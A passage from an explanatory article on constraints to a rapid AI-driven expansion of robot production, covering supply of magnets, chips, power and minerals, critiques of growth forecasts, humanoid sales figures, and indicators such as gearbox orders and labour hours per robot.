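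McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* also finds that the supply base for the parts that move a robot's joints is underdeveloped. Other industries use some of the same components, such as motors and permanent magnets, so suppliers already exist, but robot makers have to compete for the magnets. Politics can also interrupt the supply of magnets. In April 2025 China, which makes most of the world's strong permanent magnets, began to require export licences for many of them, and Elon Musk said this had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot.

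The AI that controls the robots needs chips and electricity. If each robot needed one H100, a widely used AI chip that draws up to 700 watts, a billion robots would need up to 700 gigawatts for their chips alone, about a fifth of the world's average electricity use. Many robots use much smaller chips, but making a billion advanced chips of any kind would require many new chip factories.

Binder expects electricity generation to be among the slower industries, taking about four years to double and another two to double again. Physics also limits how fast solar power can expand. If a panel takes T years to generate the energy that went into making it, panels can't double in less than about 0.69T years, even if all their output goes into making more panels. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* explains this limit using a panel that generates that energy in ten days. Present panels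 take roughly a year, so an economy running on them couldn't double in much less than eight months.

Permits could take longer than construction. In the United States, the developer of a typical power plant that opened in 2023 had applied to connect it to the grid almost five years earlier. Binder argues that regulation would delay an industrial explosion without stopping it, because if one state refused the factories, its neighbour would accept them and get rich. He also points out that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even much more expensive minerals would hardly slow growth. But factories might still have to wait for minerals. A new copper mine often takes more than a decade to open, and a factory can't make robots without copper wire.

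### Why the wait might still be long

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It suggests choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do, and then estimating the time and resources needed. The only public example it identifies is Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which he calculates could double in weeks. It calls the fruit fly comparison weak evidence because choosing a different animal or machine gives a different answer.

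This criticism applies most to the stage of very small machines, for which nobody has a design, and less to ordinary robots, since Denain and Rivière counted the gearboxes. But they left out superintelligent AI and robots that build robots, while Binder assumed AI that can already do everything people do. Nobody has yet combined a detailed list of parts with a range of assumptions about how good the AI is.

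*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. A reader who posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because even if an economy could double every year, its owners might not choose to reinvest nearly everything it makes.

Companies' own targets are also a reason for caution. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Tesla planned to make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025. Counterpoint counted 16,000 installations that year, of which Tesla accounted for slightly less than 5 per cent, or under 800. Agility Robotics had a factory able to make more than 10,000 robots a year but expected to ship only hundreds, so factory space evidently wasn't what held it back. Omdia blames hands and touch, and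 expects about 70 per cent of humanoids in 2026 to do jobs where mistakes matter relatively little.

Forecasts that spread the change over decades often still imply growth several times faster than that of today's industrial robots. IEEE Spectrum cites an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that there could be more than a billion humanoids by 2050. Reaching that number from about 70,000 at the end of 2026 would require the total to double every 21 months for 24 years.

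### What to watch for

IFR forecasts that factories will install 655,000 industrial robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, a rise of about 7 per cent a year. If installations doubled every year instead, they would reach about 5.2 million in 2029. A 2029 figure near IFR's forecast wouldn't refute Forethought or Binder if AI still couldn't do most manual work by then, since both expect rapid growth only after it can. The same figure would count heavily against them if capable robots had already been on sale for two or three years.

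Gearbox orders should give an earlier sign, because suppliers have to expand before robot makers can. A doubling of output by 2028 would match the plans that Denain and Rivière describe, while a tenfold rise would suggest that manufacturers expected far more demand. It would also help to know why people buy humanoids. In the count that WAM cites, industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 per cent of shipments in early 2026, up from about 50 per cent a year earlier, but a robot rented out to dance at a trade fair may count as commercial. Repeat orders from factories that had used the robots for a year would be much better evidence.

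The most direct measurement would be the hours of human work that go into each new robot, including making its parts and building the factory. Forethought's argument for a one-year doubling time depends on that number falling towards zero. If robot production grew tenfold while the hours per robot stayed the same, the industry would be growing quickly in the ordinary way, and it would eventually run short of workers.
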